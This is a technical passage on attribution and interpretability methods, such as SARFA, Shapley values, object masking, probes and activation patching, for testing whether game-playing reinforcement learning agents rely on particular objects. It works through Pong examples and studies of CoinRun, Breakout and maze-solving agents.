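Masking can also give a high score to an object that has no effect on the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White's best move is to trap a rook and a queen with a bishop. White's own queen isn't involved in the trap, but removing it lowers the estimated value of every move, so both blurring and masking give it a high score. Removing a certain black pawn raises the estimated value of a different bishop move without changing the value of the chosen move.

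Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), aims to give both pieces low scores. It first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action $\hat a$ loses when the object disappears:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

This is the specificity term. An object that shifts every value by the same amount has $\Delta p = 0$. For relevance, SARFA computes shares among the remaining actions only, and measures how far they change between the two states with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either term is low:

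$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

For Pong, suppose that staying still and moving down both score 0 whatever is on the screen. In the second network, moving up has a share of 0.79 in the original frame and 0.58 with the opponent hidden, so $\Delta p = 0.21$. The other two actions remain equal, so $K = 1$ and $S = 0.35$. In the first and third networks, $S = 0$ for the opponent.

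Now suppose that hiding the opponent lowers all three action scores by 1. The masking score is 1 and the blur score is 1.5, while SARFA gives 0, which is right for an agent that picks actions by their relative scores. (Puri and colleagues restate the blur score with probabilities in place of raw scores, and that version would also give 0.)

SARFA is better suited to explaining a move than to testing whether an agent relies on an object. An object that changes only the ranking of the other actions gets a low score, even though it changes the behaviour of an agent that sometimes takes those actions. If hiding an object makes the chosen action more likely, $\Delta p$ is negative, and the formula no longer gives a score between 0 and 1 as intended.

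### Hiding objects in combination

In the third network, either object can stand in for the other, so a tester has to hide both to find out that they matter. Shapley values do this systematically. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the $n$ objects in the set $F$, and $v(C)$ is the network's output when only the objects in $C$ are visible. The Shapley value of object $i$ is

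$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The value of object $i$ is the change in the output when that object is revealed, averaged over every order in which the objects can be revealed one at a time. The third network has two objects, so there are two orders. Revealing the opponent first raises $f$ from 0 to 2, and revealing it after the ball leaves $f$ unchanged. The opponent's value is therefore 1, the average of 2 and 0, and the ball's value is also 1.

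*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a similar example. A self-driving car reaches a junction with a road sign that shows an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. One version of the car turns right if it sees either the arrow or the distance, and picks at random if it sees neither. Hiding only one of them leaves the probability of turning right at 1. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.25, and the two values add up to the rise in that probability from 0.5 when both are hidden to 1 when both are visible. A second version of the car uses only the arrow, so the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

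Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total change, players who contribute equally to every group get equal scores, scores combine linearly when games do, and a player who never changes the outcome gets zero. However, a player that does change the outcome can also get zero. For example, a fourth network might output the gap between the two objects, $f = |b - e|$. Revealing the opponent first raises $f$ by 2, and revealing it second lowers $f$ by 2, so its Shapley value is 0. Masking a single object does detect the opponent's effect here, since hiding the opponent changes $f$ from 0 to 2.

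The formula also does not specify how to compute $v(C)$. A network needs a value for every input, so the hidden values must be filled in. The marginal approach takes them from other situations, regardless of what is visible. The conditional approach uses only situations that match the visible values. The difference is large when objects move together. Suppose the opponent is always level with the ball, and heights average 0 over the game. If the opponent is at 2, the ball must also be at 2, so for the first network, $f = b$, the conditional approach gives $v(\{e\}) = 2$. The opponent's Shapley value is then $\tfrac12[(2 - 0) + (2 - 2)] = 1$, although the network never uses the opponent's height.

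The second and third networks also give the opponent a conditional value of 1. If the opponent and the ball never separate in the data, conditional Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish a network that follows only the ball from one that uses the opponent. Beechey and colleagues still prefer the conditional approach, because the marginal approach can create impossible states, where a policy's output is hard to interpret. They also argue that trained networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so few features are truly irrelevant. For a test of reliance, however, the marginal approach fits the definition better, because it changes one object while holding the others fixed. A Pong frame with the opponent far from the ball is unusual but possible, and it is the kind of frame in which the three networks differ.

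| Method | $f = b$ | $f = 0.5b + 0.5e$ | $f = \max(b,e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0.5 | Undefined; 0 if the ball is slightly higher |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | Undefined; 0 if the ball is slightly higher |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | 1 | Depends on the wiring |
| Blur, policy score | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Object masking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Shapley value, hidden heights set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
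| Shapley value, conditional, $e$ always equal to $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Scores of the opponent, $e$, when both objects are at height 2.*

Other methods also hide several things at once. RISE, designed for image classifiers, masks the image in many random ways and records the output for each mask. If each object is hidden half the time, the third network's output averages 2 when the opponent is visible and 1 when it is hidden, so RISE detects the opponent's contribution.

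Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object that hiding one region at a time misses the joint effect of several. Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to draw the map. For each action $a$, this network outputs a mask $m_a$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The method then builds two versions of the frame, one that keeps the selected pixels and one that keeps the rest:

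$$s_a = s \odot m_a + r \odot (1 - m_a), \qquad \tilde s_a = s \odot (1 - m_a) + r \odot m_a,$$

where $r$ is the replacement value. The agent itself stays fixed, and its responses to both versions train the mask network. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{rest}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}}.$$

The first part rewards masks that lead the agent to its original action and contrasts them with the masks for other actions. The second part rewards leaving so little information in $\tilde s_a$ that the agent's action probabilities become equal. The third limits the mask's size, since a mask covering the whole frame would satisfy the other two.

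In the third Pong network, a mask that selects only the ball keeps $f$ at 2 and satisfies $L_{\text{action}}$. But the leftover frame still shows the opponent, so its $f$ is also 2 and $L_{\text{rest}}$ is high. Lowering $L_{\text{rest}}$ requires a mask that covers both objects. The area limit favors smaller masks, so if it is strong, the trained mask might still leave out one of the objects. The mask network can also make errors, which a tester could mistake for properties of the agent.

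### From pixel scores to one score per object

Methods that score pixels need a further step before they can answer a question about an object. The usual step is to outline the object and add up the scores inside the outline:

$$\text{score}(O) = \sum_{p \in O} \text{score}(p).$$

Summing the pixel scores favours large objects. If every pixel gets a stray score of 0.01, a ball of 4 pixels gets 0.04 and a paddle of 32 pixels gets 0.32. Averaging the scores corrects for this, but it hides an effect from a small part of a large object. If the tip of the paddle has a score of 0.64 and the remaining pixels have 0, the average is only 0.02.

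An object's score also depends on whether the tester adds signed or absolute values. A network that detects an object's edges might give +3 to the top edge and −3 to the bottom edge, which add up to 0. Adding absolute values gives 6, but it also lets stray scores accumulate because they can't cancel. A report of an object's score should therefore state which sum the tester used and how many pixels the object covers.

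An object's colour affects its score in any method that multiplies by its pixels' distance from a baseline. In integrated gradients, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every pixel that already has the baseline colour. With an all-black baseline, a black object on a grey screen scores 0, however much the agent depends on it. Using several baselines of different colours would expose this problem.

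Occlusion similarly depends on the replacement value. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* criticises covering part of an image with a grey square because the square adds a colour and edges of its own. A network may respond to the square rather than to the loss of the object. Blurring avoids new edges, but it barely changes the inside of a large block of uniform colour, since every pixel there blends with others like it. A large plain object can therefore stay visible after blurring and get a low score. Painting over the object with the background colour removes it cleanly if the background is uniform, but may create a situation that never occurs in the game, such as Pong without an opponent.

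Zuo and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for VisionMask in the game Super Mario Bros. They compared four replacement values with the following results:

| Replacement | Same action from the masked frame | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.8% | 67.5% | 20.4% | 62.3% |
| Black | 95.9% | 51.7% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
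| Average colour | 97.6% | 54.5% | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 56.9% | 25.0% | 56.6% |

Insertion and deletion measure how the probability of the agent's action changes as pixels are added or removed, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Sparseness is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the score. Using the background as the replacement gave the best insertion result, and using black gave the best deletion result. The sparseness of the maps more than doubled between black and background, so the same agent can seem to rely on a few things or on many, depending on the replacement.

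Even with a good replacement, hiding pixels one at a time can miss an object. If one pixel of a paddle is hidden, the others still show where the paddle is, so every pixel may score 0, and their sum will then be 0 too. The third network had the same problem with objects instead of pixels, and the remedy here is to hide the whole object in one step. Adding up blur scores doesn't do this, because the blurred spots overlap. The sum counts some pixels several times, and a spot centred on the ball may also blur a nearby paddle.

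Adding up the Shapley values of an object's pixels can also give the wrong total for the object, because its value as a single player can differ from that sum. The same thing can happen when political parties merge. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If A and C merge, the new party has 51 seats and can pass any bill alone, so its Shapley value is 1, although the separate values of A and C add up to only two thirds.

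Treating objects as players also makes the calculation feasible. With $n$ players there are $2^n$ combinations, which is too many to compute when the players are the 7,056 pixels of an 84 by 84 frame. Two balls and two paddles have only 16 combinations. Beechey and colleagues did the exact calculation for a Minesweeper board of 16 squares, which has 65,536 combinations in each of about 175,000 states, and they regard this as the practical limit.

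For larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to predict the scores. One network learns $v(C)$ from states with some features hidden, and another learns the Shapley values themselves. The paper proves that a flexible enough network, trained perfectly, gives exact values for every state the agent's policy visits. The proof does not cover states the policy never visits, which include many of the states where a shortcut would lead to a wrong action.

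### Scoring actions, values or returns

The same object can get different scores depending on which output the tester chooses. The blur study found that the regions that scored high for the policy generally differed a great deal from those that scored high for the value function, although one network computed both.

A value function can depend on something that the policy ignores. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this with a small grid where north is the best action from every square, so the agent goes north whatever its row number. The return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row, which is closer to the goal. For an agent in the lower row, the Shapley value of the row number is −0.5, because revealing it lowers the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8.

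The reverse happens in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every position, and every square gets a Shapley value of 0 for that prediction. But the agent still has to respond to the opponent's marks to block a winning line. A zero score for a value function is therefore no evidence that the policy ignores an object.

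The actual return requires a different calculation, because the agent must act without the hidden information. Beechey and colleagues compute $v(C)$ as the expected return when the agent sees only the features in $C$ in the state under study and all features in every other state. A second version hides the features outside $C$ in every state. At the junction with the road sign, the arrow affects which way the car turns, but its score for the return is 0 because both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length.

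Scores for the return can also reflect behaviour in other states. In the taxi problem, the destination does not affect the best action before the taxi picks up its passenger, but it gets a negative score there. When the calculation hides the passenger's location, the agent cannot tell whether the passenger is already on board, and seeing the destination makes it more likely to drive there too soon. This produces the negative score, even though an agent that sees the passenger waiting drives to the same place whatever the destination is.

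To test whether a policy ignores an object, a tester should attribute the agent's action probabilities or the differences between its action scores. For example, subtracting the score for staying still from the score for moving up removes any effect the object has equally on both, and focuses the test on the choice between those two actions. If the agent has more than two actions, a single difference is not enough, because the object could affect the others.

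### Agents with memory

A score for a single frame can mislead when the agent also has information from earlier frames. The agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* have an LSTM, a network component that carries 256 numbers forward from each frame to the next. The paper's method blurs only the current frame, so the LSTM's memory still contains whatever the network stored from earlier frames.

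This may explain a surprising map from that study. As the ball approached a strong Pong agent, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The study attributes this to the game being deterministic, so that the agent hardly needs to check the current frame. The agent might have been repeating a fixed sequence of moves or tracking the ball in memory. Blurring one frame cannot distinguish these explanations, because the ball gets a low score whether the agent remembers it or ignores it.

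The study also tested the memory by shrinking its numbers by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. The researchers call this result preliminary, since the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Because the test changes the whole memory at once, it does not show which object the stored information concerns.

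Agents without an LSTM often receive several frames at once, which causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Iyer and colleagues' agents receive four frames, and some also receive an extra layer of input that marks the position of each kind of object. If a tester erases a ghost from only the latest frame, it remains in the other three frames and in the extra layer. The ghost also seems to vanish suddenly, which the agent may never have seen in training.

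If hiding one object in one frame changes nothing, the agent may be getting the same information from somewhere else, so a score of zero does not show that it ignores the object. A better procedure is to remove the object from every frame and every extra layer of a recorded episode, then run the network through the whole edited recording with its memory empty at the start. Comparing its action scores with those from the original recording shows the effect of never having seen the object. Other objects may still supply the same information, so the tester also has to hide objects in combination or move the object to new positions.

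## Studies that look inside game-playing agents

The earliest studies of trained game agents relied on researchers' interpretations of attribution maps. Later studies also deleted features from the network or overwrote part of its activity to test whether these affected the agent's behaviour.

### Early readings of Atari agents

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* used blur maps to interpret agents that played three Atari games better than people do. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, but its map highlighted little except its own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions, and took this as evidence that it had overfitted to this opponent. After watching it play, they had first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

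Making the game less predictable would be a better test, since the agent might instead have been tracking the ball in memory. "Sticky actions", a standard setting for Atari games, make the game repeat the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step, whatever the agent chooses. An agent that replays a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the ball, while one that watches the ball can correct its position.

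*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sticky actions for this reason. Its agents' image-processing layers have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the rest of the network. In deterministic Pong, as few as 1 to 3 of 64 neurons were enough to win, and removing the active neurons reduced the agent to random play. So few neurons might be running a memorised routine, but even one could encode the difference in height between the ball and the paddle.

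Watching the agent play Space Invaders had not shown whether it sprayed shots at clusters of aliens or picked out targets. The policy's map helped show which, because it highlighted a single alien before the agent shot at it. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it. The best place for a tunnel became highlighted within a single frame and stayed highlighted until the tunnel was finished, although the researchers had expected it to stand out from early in the game.

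The study also examined agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several agents' maps highlighted corridors the agents had cleared of dots, but not the ghosts or Pac-Man. The researchers then noticed that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero, so the agent had no direct penalty to learn from. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car the agent should have avoided. The researchers guessed that the agent was steering by the mountains. They checked their method on agents with planted hints, but they did not test this guess by moving or erasing the mountains.

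### Object features in a CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end. In 2020, a group of researchers trained an agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps and then studied one layer of its network. The agent has no memory and sees only one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time, with two small squares in the corner that show its speed. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value function predicts the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

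The researchers applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, with zero activity as the baseline. This scores each of the layer's 32 channels at each location on the screen.

To make the scores easier to follow, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the 32 channels to a handful of features. This method approximates the scores using a few combinations of channels, most of which were close to a single channel. The researchers named each feature after the pieces of game images that activated it most. There was one for coins, one for buzzsaws, one for enemies moving left, and one for both enemies moving right and the agent itself.

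These names are approximate. For instance, the coin feature also responded strongly to the corner square when the square indicated that the agent was moving right at full speed.

To find mistakes, the researchers searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. In one case, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, the prediction fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's play, so the background shape is an irrelevant object that changed the value estimate but not the agent's behaviour.

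Some scores had the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one location and a negative score right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that correlations in the game caused this, and they gave a toy example. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, a network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions fit the training levels equally well, as with the weights for the cup and the bowl, so the wall's score depends on which one training reached.

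### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To test their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights so that it could no longer use a particular feature. Let $v$ be the list of 32 numbers that says how much each channel contributes to the feature. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of the layer's activity that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$ means that the feature no longer has any effect on that layer. Since each feature was nearly a single channel, this is roughly the same as cutting all of that channel's outgoing connections.

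The researchers ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. They also ran the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
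| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

*Share of levels failed, by cause.*

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often and had no measurable effect on its other failures. This is much better evidence than a map, because it shows that the agent was using the feature to avoid buzzsaws. (Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, but enemies can change direction.)

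The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. It raised the failure rate by 12.39 percentage points, about 39% of the rise caused by making buzzsaws invisible. The researchers repeated the procedure but could not raise this share above about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The same problem would affect a test of whether an agent ignores an object. If a tester removes the feature for ball 2 and the agent plays exactly as before, the agent may still rely on ball 2 through a part of the network that the tester hasn't found. Moving the ball on the screen or making it invisible tests every route through the network at once.

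### Training on only 100 levels

The researchers also trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Its predicted chance of success rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left.

To measure the effect, they trained two agents for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated how many of each agent's features they could interpret. Every agent finished more than 99% of its training levels, but the agents did very differently on new ones:

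| Training levels | New levels finished | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

*Averages over two agents and, for the ratings, two researchers.*

The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, so the ratings partly measure that fault. The researchers proposed that varied training produces interpretable features, but called this hypothesis highly unproven.

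The results on new levels don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they don't prove that the background caused the failures, since an agent can also fail because it has memorised the layout of its training levels. Attribution to the value function can't distinguish these causes either. If the pattern holds, the agents most likely to rely on the background would also be the hardest to interpret, which is a problem for testers.

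### One attention score per object

Someone who reads maps frame by frame can easily choose only the frames that support their explanation. Beylier and colleagues instead combine many maps into one score per object and track these scores throughout training. They call the result an attention profile.

They start with a fixed set $X$ of 50 inputs, each made of four frames in which every object is visible and none overlap. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer. The method keeps the smallest set $S$ of neurons that accounts for at least 90% of the total, and then works backwards from each of these neurons to the pixels. The attention given to object $o$ is

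$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x),$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that neuron. For example, suppose two neurons account for 0.6 and 0.4 of the output, and ball 2 accounts for half of the first neuron's relevance and a quarter of the second's. Ball 2 then gets $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

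The researchers trained agents on three versions of Pong. The first had a single ball, the second added an unrewarded ball 2, and the third gave +1 for each hit of ball 2 and −1 for each miss. When ball 2 earned nothing, the agents gave most of their attention to ball 1 but still gave some to ball 2. When both balls earned points, the agents gave more attention to ball 2 than to ball 1. The profiles of 50 agents from each two-ball version formed almost completely separate groups.

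*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) tested whether agents' attention matches their behaviour. In each of 100 trials, two balls reached the agent's side at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. The agents mostly hit the ball that had received more attention. Agents that got no reward for hitting one of the balls still hit it in some trials.

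Hitting ball 2 does not quite prove that the agent relies on it, because a paddle that misses ball 1 will sometimes hit ball 2 by chance. A stricter test would replay each trial with ball 1 on the same path and ball 2 on a different one, and check whether the paddle moves differently.

Beylier and colleagues also swapped the colours of the two balls, and report that the agents' preferences stayed the same. Their detailed results cover 20 new agents per version, trained with the swapped colours from the start. These agents' attention profiles again favoured ball 1 when only ball 1 earned points and ball 2 when both did, so the original pattern was not due to one colour attracting attention regardless of reward. The profiles do not show how an agent trained with the original colours would react to a swap.

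The two balls were off-white and yellow, but the agents see in greyscale. With the usual conversion, the balls differ by only about 10 brightness levels out of 255. The agents may have kept some attention on ball 2 partly because the balls were hard to tell apart.

### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues compared four training algorithms in Breakout. DQN and QR-DQN learn to estimate the return of each action, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, three times the share in the A2C and PPO agents.

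The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in the average score $r$ over ten episodes:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent scored nothing. During training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, while the A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers altered the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

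The bricks are relevant in Breakout, but recolouring them doesn't change the rules or the best move, so the DQN and QR-DQN agents were relying on an irrelevant property of a relevant object. This was not apparent from their scores in the ordinary game. DQN scored lower than the others, at about 200 points, but QR-DQN scored about 400, the same as A2C and PPO.

Part of the cause seems to be the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. The researchers trained agents with buffers that held between 100 and a million steps. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and the DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the researchers trained only three agents for each setting. Still, this is better evidence than a comparison between algorithms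 that differ in many ways, because the researchers deliberately changed the buffer and saw attention and fragility rise together.

The profile has several limits as a test of whether an agent ignores an object:

- The researchers must decide in advance which objects to include. Programs then locate each object automatically, from the game's memory or its colours. An object that nobody listed gets no score, and the profile can miss relations such as the distance between two objects.
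- Size affects the score. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its share of attention even before training began, when the agent had learned nothing. Comparing each share with that of an untrained network would help to separate the two effects.
- The amounts depend on the attribution method. The researchers repeated their main analyses with two gradient methods and with blurring, and the main differences between algorithms and between versions of Pong held up. But in Pong these three methods put more than 60% of their scores on the background. The researchers also computed them for the last hidden layer without weighting the neurons by their effect on the output, so they measure what that layer responds to and not what the policy uses.

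Beylier and colleagues also used the profile on a simulated human arm that must press whichever of four buttons matches a colour on a display. The agents gave more attention to signals from the arm's joints and muscles than to vision. The buttons never moved, so the agents could locate them using the joint and muscle signals. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by up to about 10 cm gave the buttons more attention ($p = 0.009$), although the difference was inconclusive when the researchers used gradients. The researchers suggest that the agents trained on fixed buttons had overfitted to signals about the arm's position. Moving the buttons for those agents would test this directly.

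### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers often study hidden layers with probes. A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that learns to predict a fact about the game from a layer's activity. To test whether a Pong agent encodes ball 2, a tester would record the layer's activity in many states, train the probe to predict the ball's height in some of them, and check its predictions in the others. Accurate predictions show that the layer encodes ball 2, but not that the policy uses it.

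Layers can contain information even without training. The agents with fixed random layers could play Pong, so those layers must have passed on information about where things were on the screen. A probe might well find ball 2 in layers like these, so testers should compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one.

Researchers sometimes train agents to encode the information that is later decoded from them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents trained to output their own position from the same hidden state that produces their actions. Decoding position from such an agent is weak evidence that its policy needs it. When the researchers removed the smallest weights from some networks, position sometimes became easier to decode, while the agents performed about as well as before.

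*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning to play board games. Probes could identify whose turn it was with perfect accuracy before and after this training, but in the middle layers, training moved this information away from the direction in which the network's activity varied most. The paper also tested steering, which adds the average difference in activity between two kinds of situation to see whether the output changes accordingly. In the middle layers, the direction representing whose turn it was did not by itself determine the move.

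Many networks compute their action scores entirely from the last hidden layer. If that layer contains no information about an object, the policy must ignore the object, whereas information that is present may still go unused. Absence is hard to show, however, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a CoinRun agent's second-to-last layer may not represent the coin. The agent had trained on levels with the coin at the far right, and it ran past coins placed elsewhere. The researchers trained two helper policies to decide when the agent should let an expert choose its action. One helper saw the game image, and the other saw only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer.

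| What the helper saw | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the image asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The other helper tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

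This evidence is indirect. Coins often lay on ledges, so asking for help near ledges worked well, and the helper didn't much need information about the coin, even if the layer contained it. Training a probe to predict the coin's position would be a more direct test.

The 2020 agent did have a feature for coins, even though its coins were also always at the end of the level. The results are compatible because the researchers used different networks and slightly different versions of the game, and looked at different layers. A network could also detect the coin in a middle layer, make some use of that information there, and keep no trace of it near the output.

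### Swapping activity between two situations

Activation patching tests whether part of a network affects its output. In Pong, a tester could take two frames that differ only in the position of ball 2. The tester runs the network on the first frame and saves the activity of some neurons, then runs it on the second frame with those neurons set to the saved values. If the action scores move towards those for the first frame, the position of ball 2 affects the scores through those neurons.

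*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* used 100 pairs of boards for its patching tests. The boards in each pair differed only in the position of one opposing piece, and each had a single best move, different from the other's. A successful patch therefore changes the move in a predictable way, which makes the result easy to interpret.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

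A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 whose activity marked the location of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from another maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

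The 11% control shows that the swap disturbs the agent even when the cheese's location stays the same, either because the channels carry other information or because the mixture of activity is unusual. A tester who measured only the 40% figure would overstate the effect of the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent it to the matching part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. As in the buzzsaw experiment, the network had other ways of detecting the object.

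In another experiment, researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference in activity from the network's activity while the agent chose its moves. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect, so a tester who tried only that would have missed that the cheese influenced the agent.

Patching one part of a network at a time has the same weakness as hiding one object at a time. If either of two groups of neurons can produce a behaviour alone, replacing only one may not change it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites research showing that ranking components individually can miss those whose importance depends on others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, notes broader doubts about whether the parts that patching identifies explain a model's behaviour.

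Patching is therefore best for finding out how an object affects a policy. To find out whether the object has any effect, the tester can compare the unmodified network's action scores for the two frames.

### Networks built to be easier to read

Some researchers train networks so that their wiring is easier to follow. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises connections during training so that few remain. Its Pong agents receive six numbers instead of an image: the heights of the two paddles, and the position and velocity of the ball. At one level of the penalty, every agent still won with the full 21 points. The few remaining connections revealed that the agents followed the opponent's paddle, the same flaw that Delfosse and colleagues had found in other Pong agents.

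If no chain of connections leads from an input to the actions, the policy ignores that input in every state, and no experiment is needed to show it. Checking objects this way requires a separate input for each one, which agents that take pixels as input do not have. The result also applies only to the sparse network, since an agent trained in the ordinary way on the same game might use the inputs differently.

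A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe an agent's activity with a small number of active features at a time, without changing the agent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. The features are also trained to predict the agent's action scores, which makes them more likely to keep the information that matters for its choices. The researchers then compare the features with concepts such as the chosen shape or the chosen bucket. A feature can match a concept closely and predict the action well even if the agent doesn't use it to choose. Checking this requires removing the feature and seeing which of the agent's choices change, in an experiment like the one with the buzzsaws.

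## Testing attribution methods where the answer is known

A program could draw a heat map that highlights the ball in Pong without using the agent, and the map would still look right to anyone who knows the game. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to its output, although an edge detector uses neither a network nor training data. On Pong's plain screen, an edge detector would outline the ball and both paddles whether the agent was a champion or moved at random.

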